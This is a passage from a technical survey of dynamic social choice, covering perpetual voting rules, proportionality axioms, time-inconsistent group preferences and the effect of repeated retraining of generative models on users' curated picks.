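| 5 | 3 × ¼ = 0.75 | 2 × ½ = 1 | Indian |

The next five dinners also split three to two. The rule violates Condorcet consistency by design, since it does not always choose French food even though a majority prefers it every week. It respects unanimity, because an alternative that everyone approves has all the weight behind it. The weights also carry over to other subjects, so friends who lost a vote on restaurants have more say in choosing a film.

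Lackner proposes three axioms for such rules. Simple proportionality applies when each of n voters approves only one alternative and never switches to another. It requires each alternative to win as many of the first n rounds as it has supporters. Independence of unanimous decisions requires that adding a decision on which everyone agrees never changes the other results. Bounded dry spells requires a limit on how many rounds in a row any voter can lose, and this limit may depend only on the number of voters.

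Perpetual PAV satisfies only the first. Suppose the friends begin with 100 dinners at a restaurant they all like. Everyone's weight falls to 1/101, and the two who like Indian food must then wait through 51 French dinners before the first Indian one. Perpetual Reset adds 1 to a voter's weight after each loss and returns it to 1 after a win. Under this rule, nobody in a group of five can lose eight times in a row, but the friends would alternate between the two cuisines, which gives the minority more than its share.

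Lackner reports that another rule, Perpetual Consensus, satisfies all three axioms. Everyone starts with a weight of 1 and gains 1 in each round, and the winner's supporters lose a total of n, split equally among them. A unanimous decision should therefore leave all weights unchanged, because each voter gains 1 and loses 1. However, the rule deducts weight only from voters whose weight is positive. After French, Indian, French and Indian dinners, the three voters who prefer French have a weight of 5/3 each and the two who prefer Indian have 0, so only the three would lose weight after a unanimous dinner. The next two contested dinners would then be French and Indian, whereas without the unanimous dinner both would have been French. The rule therefore violates the second axiom unless it is changed to deduct weight from everybody after unanimous decisions.

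### Multiplying utilities over time

Approvals don't show how much people gain. Freeman, Zahedi and Conitzer (2017), in *Fair and Efficient Social Choice in Dynamic Settings*, use numerical utilities and try to maximise the product of everyone's total utility over all rounds. In their example, two people choose in each round from three options, which give them utilities of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Maximising the product separately in each round always selects the third option. Alternating between the first two would give each person an average of 1.5 per round instead of 1.

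Their Greedy algorithm picks the option that maximizes the product of the running totals. In the first round it picks the compromise, the only option that leaves nobody at zero. The totals are then (1, 1), and all three options would give a product of 4. If the tie goes to the first person, the totals become (4, 1). The three options would then give products of 7, 16 and 10, so the second person wins and the totals become (4, 4). From then on the two take turns winning.

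A second algorithm, Proportional Fair, maximises the sum of people's percentage gains. Suppose two people's totals so far are 1 and 3. An option worth (2, 3) scores 2/1 + 3/3 = 3, and one worth (3, 1) scores 3/1 + 1/3, or about 3.3, so Proportional Fair picks the second. Greedy picks the first because it gives a higher product of the new totals, 3 × 6 = 18 rather than 4 × 4 = 16. Freeman and colleagues tested both algorithms on records of twelve computer applications competing for extra power over 497 rounds. Without information about later rounds, each algorithm achieved about 80 per cent of the Nash welfare of the best plan made with full knowledge.

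### What a rule can guarantee a minority

A fair share is harder to define when preferences change. Suppose eight voters choose between a and b three times, and each has a different one of the eight possible sequences of favourites. Whichever options win, one voter loses all three times, despite agreeing with half the group in every round. Lackner uses this example to show that no rule can guarantee every individual a share based on how many others agree with them.

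Most later research studies guarantees for groups. Suppose a quarter of the voters agree on some alternative in each of twelve rounds. Proportional justified representation (PJR) requires at least three winners that someone in the group approves, though not necessarily the same person each time. Extended justified representation (EJR) requires a single member to approve at least three winners. The weakest version, justified representation (JR), requires only one winner that a member approves, provided the group is large enough or agrees often enough.

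Borodin and Lueger (2026), in *Online Temporal Voting*, review results showing that when preferences are revealed one round at a time, a rule called Perpetual Phragmén achieves PJR, but no rule can guarantee EJR. When all preferences are known in advance, EJR is always achievable, and so is EJR+, a stronger axiom that *Strengthening Proportionality in Temporal Voting* (2025) adapts from committee elections.

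Rankings make proportionality harder to guarantee. In *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences*, Hazon, Schmerler and Teh (2026) treat a voter's top few alternatives as approved and require proportionality at every cutoff. They prove that no version of EJR can then be guaranteed, even with full knowledge of the future. In their opening example, annotators rank a language model's responses. Half prefer the most concise response, a third the most detailed and a sixth the most cautious. If developers always train on the response with the most first places, the first group wins every time. A proportional selection over twelve prompts would choose the concise response six times, the detailed one four times and the cautious one twice.

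Proportionality can also reduce total satisfaction. Ten majority votes give the friends 30 satisfied diners in total (3 × 10), but Perpetual PAV gives 26 (3 × 6 + 2 × 4). *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (Teh, 2026) studies the worst-case ratio between such totals. For JR, the loss becomes negligible when there are many more rounds than voters. For PJR and the stronger axioms, it can grow with the square root of the number of voters when there are about as many rounds as voters.

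A rule with memory can strongly limit each person's losses if any two people rarely conflict. Suppose that in each of ten votes Ann accepts only x, two people accept only y, and everyone else accepts both. If the two opponents are different each time, 21 voters are enough for Ann to lose all ten votes under majority rule, although she never conflicts with anyone twice. Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer (2025), in *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting*, prove that a rule with memory can prevent this. With two options, T rounds and at most C conflicts between any two people, it can limit each person's losses to roughly √(T × C), apart from logarithmic factors.

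All these rules give voters a reason to hide their satisfaction. Perpetual Phragmén divides a load for each win among a group of its supporters, and favours groups that have carried little load so far. Suppose three voters all want *a* in the first round and three different things in the second. If they are honest, each carries a third of the load for *a*, and a tie-break decides the second round. If just one of them claims to want *b* in the first round, that voter still gets *a*, carries no load and wins the second round. As Freeman and colleagues point out, nobody can distinguish this voter from someone who is really unhappy with *a*.

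Taking turns removes this incentive, since people can't gain by lying on their own turn and have no influence on anyone else's. Lackner and Maly (2021), in *Perpetual Voting: The Axiomatic Lens*, reject it as unproportional. If the two friends who like Indian food go first, for example, the other three win neither of the first two dinners, although their proportional share is 1.2. But Borodin and Lueger show that turn-taking falls short of PJR by at most a constant number of wins, however long the voting continues. Over hundreds of rounds, that shortfall may be acceptable in return for honest ballots.

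### When the decisions change the voters

The friends' tastes are fixed, but most of the guarantees above also hold when preferences change for outside reasons. If preferences respond to earlier decisions, the order of the rounds matters, as Elkind and colleagues note. A planner also can't list everyone's future preferences in advance, as the methods that achieve EJR with full knowledge of the future require, because those preferences depend on which options win.

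Guarantees that don't rely on the future still hold, at least formally, when people change their ballots in response to earlier decisions. Perpetual Phragmén's choice in each round depends only on the ballots so far, so it would have made the same choices if the ballots people end up casting had been fixed from the start. PJR therefore still holds. Kozachinskiy and colleagues explicitly allow for such reactions by letting an adversary choose everyone's approvals in each round after seeing the earlier decisions, but the resulting preferences must still satisfy their limit on the number of conflicts.

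However, the guarantees may no longer protect what the minority originally wanted. Suppose the first French dinner converts the two friends who like Indian food. Perpetual PAV then chooses French food every week, and the two count as satisfied in nine weeks out of ten. This is far more than the four wins PJR entitles them to, yet the group never eats Indian food. Total satisfaction, counting each diner once per week, is 48, compared with 26 when tastes were fixed. A planner who wants a high total and has to satisfy PJR would therefore have a reason to convert the minority instead of accommodating it.

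Credit for past losses can also lose its value. Suppose four friends like French food and a fifth, Eve, likes Indian. Under Perpetual PAV, French food wins the first three dinners, which leaves Eve with a weight of 1 and the others with ¼ each. If she now comes to like French food, she has no use for an Indian dinner. But her credit still counts in other votes, so she would outweigh three of the others combined in a vote between two films. It is unclear whether she is still owed anything for three dinners she no longer minds.

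The opposite problem arises when people regret a win. Suppose a resident votes three times to close her street to cars, wins each time and then comes to hate the closures. Under Perpetual PAV she has a weight of ¼, while a neighbour who opposed all three closures has a weight of 1, even though they both now dislike the closures and want the same thing.

One could revise the record after each round to count only the past winners that each voter approves of now. This would restore the resident's weight, but it would also remove the extra weight Eve gained from losing, so a majority could avoid compensating the voters it had outvoted by persuading them to approve of the past winners. Judging the record by people's original preferences would preserve those voters' claims to compensation, but would compensate them with dinners that nobody wants. Elkind and colleagues suggest studying limits on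 how preferences change, such as letting voters start approving of alternatives but never stop. Voters would then never regret a past win, but a minority could still learn to accept whatever the majority chose.

### Adding the past to the state

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, observe that fairness often depends on how a process reached its present state. For example, two countries may each receive 40,000 vaccine doses over four months, but if one gets all of its doses in the first two months, monthly checks would show an imbalance that the final totals don't. In Freeman and colleagues' example, the available utilities are the same in every round, yet Greedy favours the second person at totals of (4, 1) and the first at (1, 4), which a policy that uses only present preferences can't do.

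The remedy is to include each person's accumulated reward in the state. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with this larger state, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP if the reward for each action is the increase in welfare it causes. These increases add up to the final welfare, so a policy that maximises their sum also maximises welfare. The same method would let a planner handle Parkes and Procaccia's changing preference profiles while also accounting for who lost earlier votes.

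Recording past wins makes the state space much larger. Five voters with two alternatives have 32 profiles. If the state also records how many of ten rounds each voter has won, each profile has up to 11⁵ = 161,051 possible records, which gives about 5.2 million states in total. If all five voters are of a single type, grouping them reduces these to 65,780 classes, compared with six without the record. For any fixed number of rounds, the number of classes is still polynomial in the number of voters, but the exponent now grows with the number of rounds.

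Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, limit this growth by discounting past utility. Before adding each round's utility, they multiply a person's running total by a factor such as 0.9. If nobody can gain more than 1 per round, no total can exceed 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10, so the same grid of values covers the possible totals however long the process lasts. In their experiments, a learning algorithm found fair policies with discounted totals but failed with undiscounted totals as the number of rounds increased.

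Discounting also helps when newcomers join. If Alice has received everything for ten rounds because she was alone, a rule that used undiscounted totals might have to give Bob everything for a long time after he joins. Discounting also reduces the weight of records made under outdated preferences. But a win from twenty rounds ago counts for only about 12 per cent as much as a new one, so people who won unfairly in the past soon regain almost their full claim.

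Even with the right state, the optimal policy may be too hard to compute. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that maximising the Nash welfare of accumulated rewards is APX-hard, so no efficient algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the optimum unless P = NP. This holds even when the result of every action is known in advance, because allocating indivisible items one at a time to people who value them differently is already this hard. Maximising the product of expected rewards is much easier, but that objective scores two people taking turns the same as a single coin toss that decides who wins every round.

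## Forward-looking voters and groups that reverse their plans

The models so far mostly treat a ballot as a report of what the voter prefers at the moment. But a voter who looks ahead may vote against the option she likes best because of what it would lead other people to want. Suppose three residents vote each month on whether to leave the high street open to cars, close it at weekends or close it all week. Their present rankings are:

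- Ann: weekends, open, all week
- Ben: all week, weekends, open
- Cara: open, weekends, all week

Weekend closure is the Condorcet winner. But after a month of it, Cara would come to share Ben's ranking, and the two of them would close the street all week from then on. Say Ann values weekend closure at 1 a month, an open street at 0 and all-week closure at −1. At a discount factor of 0.9, a weekend closure now would bring her 1 this month and −9 over all later months. She therefore votes with Cara to keep the street open, although she and Ben would both prefer weekend closure this month. She would do the same at any discount factor above ½. (Cara is judging by her present tastes. If she counted her later enjoyment of a closed street, she might vote for the trial herself.)

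A planner who used a social choice MDP would wrongly conclude from Ann's ballot that she dislikes weekend closures, and would then account for the later months a second time.

The same reasoning applies when a decision changes who can vote. Roessler, Shelegia and Strulovici (2016), in *Collective Commitment*, mention clubs, where admitting new members dilutes existing members' power. A member who would enjoy the newcomers' company may still vote to keep them out.

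### Programmes that no majority wants to leave

Voters like Ann compare whole courses of events, so the Condorcet winner for a single month may still lose a majority vote. *A Solution Concept for Majority Rule in Dynamic Settings* (Bernheim and Slavov, 2009) extends the idea of a Condorcet winner to groups that decide repeatedly. It uses policy programmes, which specify what the group will choose after every possible history of earlier choices, as Vartiainen (2011) explains in *One-deviation principle and endogenous political choice*. A programme is a dynamic Condorcet winner if, after every history, including those the programme would never produce, no majority would gain by choosing something else once and then following the programme again.

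Such a programme can exist even when majority preferences form a cycle. In the earlier cycle, voters with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A by majority. Suppose each voter values their first choice at 2 a round, their second at 1 and their last at 0, and the group chooses A in every round under the following programme. If a majority ever replaces the current option with the one that beats it, the group moves to the third option in the next round and stays there under the same rule. After any other departure, the group returns to the option it left.

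The second and third voters prefer C to A and could vote for it, but the group would then move to B, the third voter's last choice. At a discount factor of 0.9, the third voter would get 2 from one round of C and nothing afterwards, compared with 10 from keeping A. The first voter also prefers to keep A, so a majority supports the programme. The same holds at any discount factor of at least ½. Bernheim and Slavov prove more generally that dynamic Condorcet winners exist when members are sufficiently patient.

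The same programme could keep B or C just as well, so the result explains how the group can stick to a choice but not which one it will make. The result also depends on a threat, which can fail if decisions change preferences. Suppose the first voter's ranking would change to CAB as soon as C won. No majority would then move from C to B, so the second and third voters could safely replace A with C.

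### Patient and impatient members

A group is time consistent if it still wants to follow its plan when the time comes to act on it. Someone with a constant discount factor has this property, but a group of such people can lack it. Suppose two members share every benefit equally and the group maximises their average discounted utility:

| | Now | Next round | Two rounds from now |
|---|---|---|---|
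| Impatient member's weight | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Patient member's weight | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Average | 1 | 0.7 | 0.53 |

Given a choice between 10 now and 14 in the next round, the group takes the 10, because the 14 is worth only 14 × 0.7 = 9.8. If both options are one round further off, the 10 is worth 7 and the 14 is worth about 7.4, so the group plans to wait for the 14. A round later, it faces the original choice and takes the 10. Neither member has changed their mind. The impatient member always wanted the 10 and the patient one the 14, but the patient member cares more about distant rounds and so has more influence over plans for them.

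This can lead a group to put something off forever. In the earlier street example, leaving the street open earned 1 a month, while closing it earned nothing until opinion turned and 2 a month after that. Suppose the council has one member with a discount factor of 0.9 and three with 0.5. On average, closing the street now is worth about 5.1 to them, closing it next month about 5.2, and never closing it 4. The council therefore decides to close it next month. But each month it makes the same calculation and postpones the closure again, so the street never closes, which is the worst of the three plans.

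Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that other ways of combining preferences have similar problems. In their model, all members evaluate the same stream of consumption. Each member has a constant discount factor and a utility for each round that increases smoothly with consumption. The group ranks streams by a smooth collective utility function that respects unanimity, meaning that it prefers one stream to another if every member does. Time consistency, in their sense, requires that the ranking of two streams stay the same when both are delayed by one round and preceded by the same first round. It also requires that the ranking not depend on rounds in which the streams are identical.

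They prove that a collective utility function with all these properties must use one member's discount factor and ignore everyone with a different one. If all the discount factors differ, that member is a dictator, though the dictator may change when the members' preferences change. The theorem doesn't apply if everyone has the same discount factor, since the group can then average their utilities. The conflict also disappears with only two rounds.

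To see why a compromise fails, suppose the two members above agree to use a discount factor of 0.7, and the group is considering a change that adds 47 units of utility now, takes away 140 in the next round and adds 100 in the round after. The change is worth 47 − 70 + 25 = 2 to the impatient member and 47 − 126 + 81 = 2 to the patient one. At 0.7 it is worth 47 − 98 + 49 = −2, so the group would reject a change that both members want.

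Social choice MDPs use a single discount factor. Their optimal policies are time consistent even when voters' preferences change, because the planner accounts for those changes from the start. But if voters discount the future differently, the planner must favor those who share the chosen factor or, if none do, risk overruling everyone.

Majority voting has the problem too. Jackson and Yariv prove that if voters differ only in their discount factors, and no majority shares one, majority preferences over streams contain cycles. In their example, three voters with discount factors of 0, ½ and 1 compare a constant stream with streams A and B, which change its first three rounds by (+1, −6, +6) and (+2, −6, +3). The first and third voters prefer A to the constant stream, the first and second prefer B to A, and the second and third prefer the constant stream to B.

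Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, also studied how people choose on behalf of such groups. Sixty participants chose between payments to groups of three, with token colours representing different rounds. In one choice, two members had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and the third received the same amount either way. The first two would each receive either 105 tokens now or 160 in the next round, worth 210 and 176 in total to them. When both options were delayed by a round, the totals were 116 and 136. More than a third of participants chose the 105 tokens without the delay and the 160 with it. Over several such pairs of choices, three-quarters of participants showed a bias towards the present, and only one was consistent throughout. About a third acted as if they were maximising total payoffs, while the rest also gave some weight to equality.

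However, no participant had to carry out or abandon a plan. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, point out that a test of time consistency would let participants choose a stream, pay them its first round, and then ask them to choose again.

### Keeping a plan by changing the weights

Millner and Heal argue that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency combines two other properties:

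- Stationarity: the group's present ranking of two options stays the same if both move equally far into the future.
- Time invariance: the group ranks options in the same way at every date, counting from that date.

Together these imply time consistency, but a group can be time consistent without having either. The group choosing between 10 and 14 violates stationarity, but it reverses its plan only because it gives both members equal weight again in the next round. It would keep the plan if it multiplied each member's weight by that member's discount factor after every round. If member i starts with weight wᵢ and has discount factor δᵢ, the weight after t rounds is

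wᵢ(t) = wᵢδᵢᵗ ÷ (w₁δ₁ᵗ + w₂δ₂ᵗ + … + wₙδₙᵗ)

After one round, the patient member's weight is about 0.64 and the impatient member's is 0.36. Waiting for the 14 is then worth about 10.6, so the group waits. On the council, the patient member's weight rises from 25 to 37.5 per cent after a month, which is enough for the council to close the street as planned.

The drawback is that the impatient member gradually loses all influence. In the group of two, that member's weight falls to about 5 per cent after five rounds. Alcalá (2018), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, derives the same weights from the efficient sharing of consumption and savings, and shows that only the most patient member keeps any weight in the long run. Pakhnin (2021), in *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, notes that when members consume separately, even a tiny difference in patience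 eventually leaves the less patient with almost nothing. They borrow to consume more at first and have to repay the debt later.

Whether this is unfair depends on how one treats the past. Millner and Heal imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. A planner who reset the weights to be equal when the twins were 70 would give some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Millner and Heal think most people would object, because Ada has already enjoyed her share. The changing weights avoid this transfer because they are equivalent to giving each twin's lifetime utility a constant weight from the day of the inheritance. Millner and Heal also cite research by Adams and colleagues, who found that weights of this kind could explain much of households' spending, while a single shared discount factor could not.

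Zuber (2011), in *The aggregation of preferences*, finds that a group can ignore the past, be time consistent and respect unanimity only if each member's utility adds up over time and group welfare is a weighted sum of these utilities. For the group's preferences to be stationary as well, everyone must have the same constant discount rate.

Nash welfare is a product of utilities, not a weighted sum, so a group that maximises it can't ignore earlier rounds. In the earlier example with options worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), the best plan for two rounds gives each person one win, for a product of 9. If the group forgets the first person's win, it will choose the compromise in the second round, as it would in a single vote, and the product falls to 4. Rules that track who lost earlier votes therefore need those records to keep the group to its plan, as well as to be fair.

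### Binding a later majority

Ann would support weekend closures if the residents could promise never to go further. But groups often can't agree on such a promise, as Roessler and colleagues show with three equally large groups of voters considering a moderate reform. If the reform passes, there is a chance, here ½, that a more radical version becomes possible, and the voters can then decide whether to adopt it. The expected payoffs are:

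| Plan | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reform | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate reform only | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Moderate reform, then radical if possible | −0.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

Without a promise, B and C would vote for the radical version whenever they could. A and C foresee this and block any reform. A and B would prefer a promise to stop at the moderate reform over no reform. But B and C prefer leaving the radical version open over making that promise, and A and C prefer no reform over leaving it open. The vote on promises therefore has no Condorcet winner.

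Roessler and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the group decides each step, and chooses between plans, by simple majority. They assume that the same voters make a finite series of choices between two options and are never indifferent. If some plan beats the one that forward-looking voters would otherwise follow, the two plans belong to a majority cycle. One solution is to vote before people know which group they will belong to. Everyone would then agree on the plan that allows the radical reform, because its expected value is 0.5, compared with ⅓ for the moderate reform alone and 0 for no reform.

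The theorem extends to other voting rules under a condition called power consistency. If two plans differ in only one later decision, the people who can choose between the plans must be the same people who could make that decision when it arises. Changing preferences can violate this condition. In the street example, the present Cara votes on the promise, but the later Cara would vote on all-week closure. Ann and Ben would vote for a promise to stop at weekend closures over an open street, and Ann and the present Cara would vote for it over weekend closures without a promise. The promise is therefore a Condorcet winner, but a month later Ben and Cara would vote to break it.

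The argument for binding the residents is that otherwise they get no closure, although most want one. The promise would also protect Ann from a change in Cara that Ann could foresee but not prevent. But it lets the present Cara overrule the later Cara, who will have experienced weekend closures and will have to live with the result. Her experience is a good reason to let her vote again if it has taught her something about the street, but a weaker one if she has merely got used to the closures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* suggests that inconsistency may be inevitable for someone so transformed that no large-scale concerns connect their earlier and later choices.

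The case for revision is stronger when different people will make the later decisions. Millner and Heal describe a country that discovers enough oil to last for generations. Each generation will probably decide how much to extract by weighing the views of the people alive at the time, whatever earlier generations planned. Roessler and colleagues note that power consistency can express fairness to later members, because it stops present members from settling matters that later members would normally decide.

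A temporary promise may be enough. At a discount factor of 0.9, Ann would support weekend closures if the residents promised not to go further for seven months, because the good months would then outweigh all the later bad ones. Ben and the later Cara would have to wait six months after Cara's change of mind to close the street all week. Ann and the present Cara would still prefer a permanent promise, so the residents would choose the temporary one only if the permanent one was not on the ballot.

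## Repeated retraining when users' preferences stay fixed

People's choices among AI outputs often become training data for later models. The image generator Midjourney, for example, shows users four pictures for each prompt and lets them enlarge a favourite. The JourneyDB dataset contains pictures that users picked this way. A model trained on such data produces more of what people picked. People then pick from its outputs, and the next model trains on the new picks. This loop can change a model's outputs a great deal even if nobody's taste changes.

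### The curation operator

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, gave the loop a mathematical form. Let pₜ(x) be the share of output x among everything the model produces in round t, and let r(x) be a fixed reward that measures how much people like x. A person sees a pool of K outputs drawn at random from the model and picks one, choosing each with a probability proportional to e^r(x). This is the Bradley-Terry model of choice, extended from pairs to larger pools. If two outputs differ in reward by 1, the person picks the better one 73 per cent of the time. The next model reproduces the picked outputs exactly, so

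pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) × H(x)

where H(x) is K times the chance that a person picks x from a pool containing it, averaged over the other K − 1 outputs. This step from one model to the next is the curation operator.

Suppose a model produces only two outputs, A with a reward of 1 and B with a reward of 0, and it produces A 60 per cent of the time. People choose one output from each pair they are shown. In 36 per cent of pairs both outputs are A, and in 48 per cent there is one of each, in which case people choose A 73 per cent of the time. A's share in the next model is therefore 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.73, or 71 per cent. The same calculation gives 81 per cent after the second round.

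Larger pools speed this up. As K grows, H(x) approaches e^r(x) divided by the average of e^r over the model's outputs. With very large pools, A's share rises from 60 per cent to 80 after one round and 92 after two. If A started with 1 per cent, it would have a majority after five rounds with very large pools and after twelve with pairs.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, so it stops rising only when all the remaining outputs have the same reward. Eventually, the model produces only the outputs with the highest reward, in their original proportions. With very large pools, t rounds of curation give the same result as RLHF with a penalty of weight 1/t for moving away from the original model. So developers who keep retraining on users' picks optimise more and more strongly for users' preferences, even if they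 never build a reward model.

Adding original data to each training set limits the effect. In the example with pairs, if half of each training set is original data in which A has 60 per cent, A's share settles at about 70 per cent. If only a tenth is original, it settles at about 92 per cent.

Later research considers curators who are less alike or even hostile. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) retrained an image model on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. With honest curation, the model produced more and more aeroplanes, the class with the highest reward. When some curators were hostile, adding a limited amount of real data did not protect the model. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) studies curators who differ from one another.

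### An owner and a public

*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) describes retraining as dynamic social choice between two parties with fixed rewards. In each round, the model's owner selects from a pool of outputs and trains the next model on the selection. The public then selects from the new model's outputs by sharing or upvoting them, and these picks join the dataset. Unlike in a social choice MDP, the preference profile never changes, and the state is the mix of outputs the model produces.

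If a party's favourites are the outputs to which it gives its highest reward, the long-run result depends on how far the two sets of favourites overlap:

- If the owner and the public have the same favourites, only those survive. Agreement therefore does nothing to preserve variety.
- If they share some favourites, only the shared ones survive.
- If they share none, only the owner's favourites survive, and among these only the ones the public likes best.

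In the last result, the owner sets the range of outputs and the public only refines it. Falahati and colleagues attribute this to the owner selecting first. Falahati (2026) repeats in a master's thesis, *Pluralistic Alignment in Recursive Retraining of Generative Models*, that the order of selection is critical.

The claim is doubtful. Suppose a company trains a shopping assistant that can give four kinds of response:

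| Response | Owner's reward | Public's reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard sell | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Soft sell | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Balanced review | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Criticism | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The owner's favourites are the two kinds of selling, and the public's is criticism. Falahati and colleagues assume that the next model exactly matches the owner's selection, so if the owner selects again from that model's outputs, the public's picks never affect training. Both kinds of selling then survive in their original proportions, although according to the theorem only the soft sell should survive. The result for partly shared favourites fails too, because all the owner's favourites would survive, whether or not the public shared them.

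The paper also describes the owner's pool as part of the dataset, which would let the public's picks back in. Suppose, then, that both selections reweight the model. With very large pools, the owner and the public each multiply every response's share by e raised to their own reward for it, in either order, and the shares are rescaled to add up to 1. After many rounds, the share of the response with the highest sum of rewards approaches 1. That response is the balanced review, although it is neither party's favourite. The results for identical and partly shared favourites do hold under this rule, because a shared favourite always has the highest possible sum. Keeping old data in the dataset would slow the process but favour the same response.

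With smaller pools the order can matter, but only because whoever goes first gets one extra selection at the start. After that selection, the endless alternation is the same as if the other side had gone first. For example, suppose there are only two outputs, the owner prefers one by 1, the public prefers the other by 1, and both choose between pairs. Whoever goes first wins if the owner's favourite begins with between about 44 and 56 per cent of the mass. Outside that range, the output that was more common at the start wins, whoever goes first.

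An owner can still dominate by selecting more strongly. If the owner filtered the assistant's responses three times for each selection by the public, the soft sell would score 3 × 4 + 1 = 13 and the balanced review 3 × 3 + 3 = 12, so the soft sell would win, consistent with the theorem. A developer who filters heavily before release may well have this power, but it would come from the amount of filtering, not the order.

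### The experiments

Falahati and colleagues tested their results on points in a plane and on short texts. In the first experiment, the owner and the public each preferred points inside their own circle. In each round, the owner selected 100 points from a dataset that began with 1,000. A simple statistical model learned from these points and generated 200 more, and the public selected 50 of the new points to add to the dataset. After 100 rounds, the points lay inside the shared circle when both parties had the same one, in the overlap when the circles partly overlapped, and in the owner's circle when the circles were separate.

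The result for separate circles seems to support the owner's advantage, since the sum of the two rewards is equally high at the near edge of each circle. But the owner selected more strictly as well as earlier, keeping at most one point in ten while the public kept one in four. A run with the order reversed and the strictness unchanged would show whether order or strictness mattered.

In the second experiment, the parties had preferences about text length, and they repeatedly retrained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. When both wanted four words, the average length reached four within ten rounds. When their preferred ranges did not overlap, it settled at around four words. The paper gives two versions of the owner's range, however. If the owner wanted three or four words and the public five or six, four words is the public's best choice within the owner's range, as the theorem predicts.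 If the owner wanted one to three, as the set-up states, four words lies between the two ranges and looks more like a compromise.

### Truthfulness and exaggeration

Another theorem in *The Alignment Game*, that neither party can gain by misreporting its rewards, also depends on whether the owner sets the range. The theorem holds if the owner's favourites set the range and the choice among them depends on the public's rewards, a procedure economists call a serial dictatorship. The owner gets a favourite by being honest, and the public cannot widen the range by misreporting. The theorem also holds, trivially for the public, if only the owner's picks train the model. In both cases the owner is in effect a dictator, much as the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem would suggest for a procedure that nobody can manipulate.

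If both parties reweight the model, the truthfulness theorem fails. Suppose the public acts as if its rewards were four times as large. The rewards for criticism then sum to 0 + 16 = 16 and those for the balanced review to 3 + 12 = 15, so criticism takes over and the public's true reward rises from 3 to 4. Users can do this without picking anything they dislike. They only have to choose criticism over a balanced review 98 per cent of the time, instead of the 73 per cent they would choose honestly. The owner could exaggerate in the same way. Adding up rewards thus gives the public real influence, but it also favours whoever selects most decisively.

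### Three properties that conflict

Falahati and colleagues also prove an impossibility theorem. When the two parties' favourites differ, their procedure can't have all three of these properties:

- Full coverage: outputs that are favourites of only one party keep a positive share in the long run, and this holds for both parties.
- Symmetric influence: exchanging the parties' rewards does not change the long-run result.
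- Independence of the starting distribution: any two initial models that can produce every output lead to the same long-run result.

This theorem still holds under reweighting with large pools. If the assistant could give only the hard sell and criticism, their sums would be equal, so both would keep their original shares forever. Coverage and symmetry would hold, but the result would depend on the starting distribution. If the sums differed at all, one response would disappear and coverage would fail. Coverage and independence therefore conflict even without symmetry.

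A related theorem shows that no asymmetric sequential procedure can be unaffected by who goes first, Pareto optimal and certain to give a unique result at the same time. With large pools that reweight the model, the first two properties hold, and the result is unique unless several outputs tie for the highest sum.

Falahati and colleagues describe the impossibility as applying to every recursive procedure based on Bradley-Terry choices. That is too broad, as a second paper from the same group shows. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026), two reward functions don't act one after the other. For each pick, the procedure chooses one of them at random, using the first with probability q and the second otherwise. With large pools, the update is

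pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) × [ q × e^r₁(x)/Z₁ + (1 − q) × e^r₂(x)/Z₂ ]

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the current averages of e^r₁ and e^r₂. An output that becomes rare under this rule can recover, because one group's picks strongly favour it and the other group's picks can't cancel them. In a sequence of selections, they can.

Suppose there are two outputs, each group prefers a different one by the same amount, and q is 0.6. If the difference in reward is 5, the first group's favourite settles at 60 per cent as long as both outputs exist at the start. Falahati and colleagues prove that the shares approach q and 1 − q as the groups' preferences become stronger. This limiting division maximises the first share raised to the power q times the second raised to the power 1 − q, a weighted form of Nash welfare. The friends who drew a ballot at random to choose a restaurant reached the same kind of division. With q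 = 0.5, both outputs end at 50 per cent, so in this example the procedure has all three of the supposedly incompatible properties.

Weak preferences and small pools undermine this protection. If the difference in reward is 1, the first group's favourite settles at 72 per cent when q is 0.6 and takes over completely when q is 0.8. When the pool is a pair, the majority's favourite always takes over, however strong the preferences, because it is more likely to win whenever the pair contains both outputs, and pairs of identical outputs have no effect.

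For larger pools, suppose people always pick their favourite if it appears. When the minority's favourite is rare, the fraction of pools containing it is about K times its share, and the minority makes a fraction 1 − q of the picks. The favourite's share therefore recovers only if K × (1 − q) is more than 1. If a site shows four pictures at a time, the minority must make more than a quarter of the picks. If it makes 40 per cent, its favourite settles at 32 per cent. Pairwise comparisons are common in RLHF, so a developer who hopes to preserve variety by mixing annotators would need to consider pool size as well as the mix.

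### When a reward model stands in for people

In the loops above, the selections reflect what the parties actually like, so the main danger is a loss of variety. In iterative RLHF, the language model instead learns from a reward model, which developers keep retraining on judgments of the latest responses, and quality can fall too. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) traces this decline in quality to a missing term in the usual training method.

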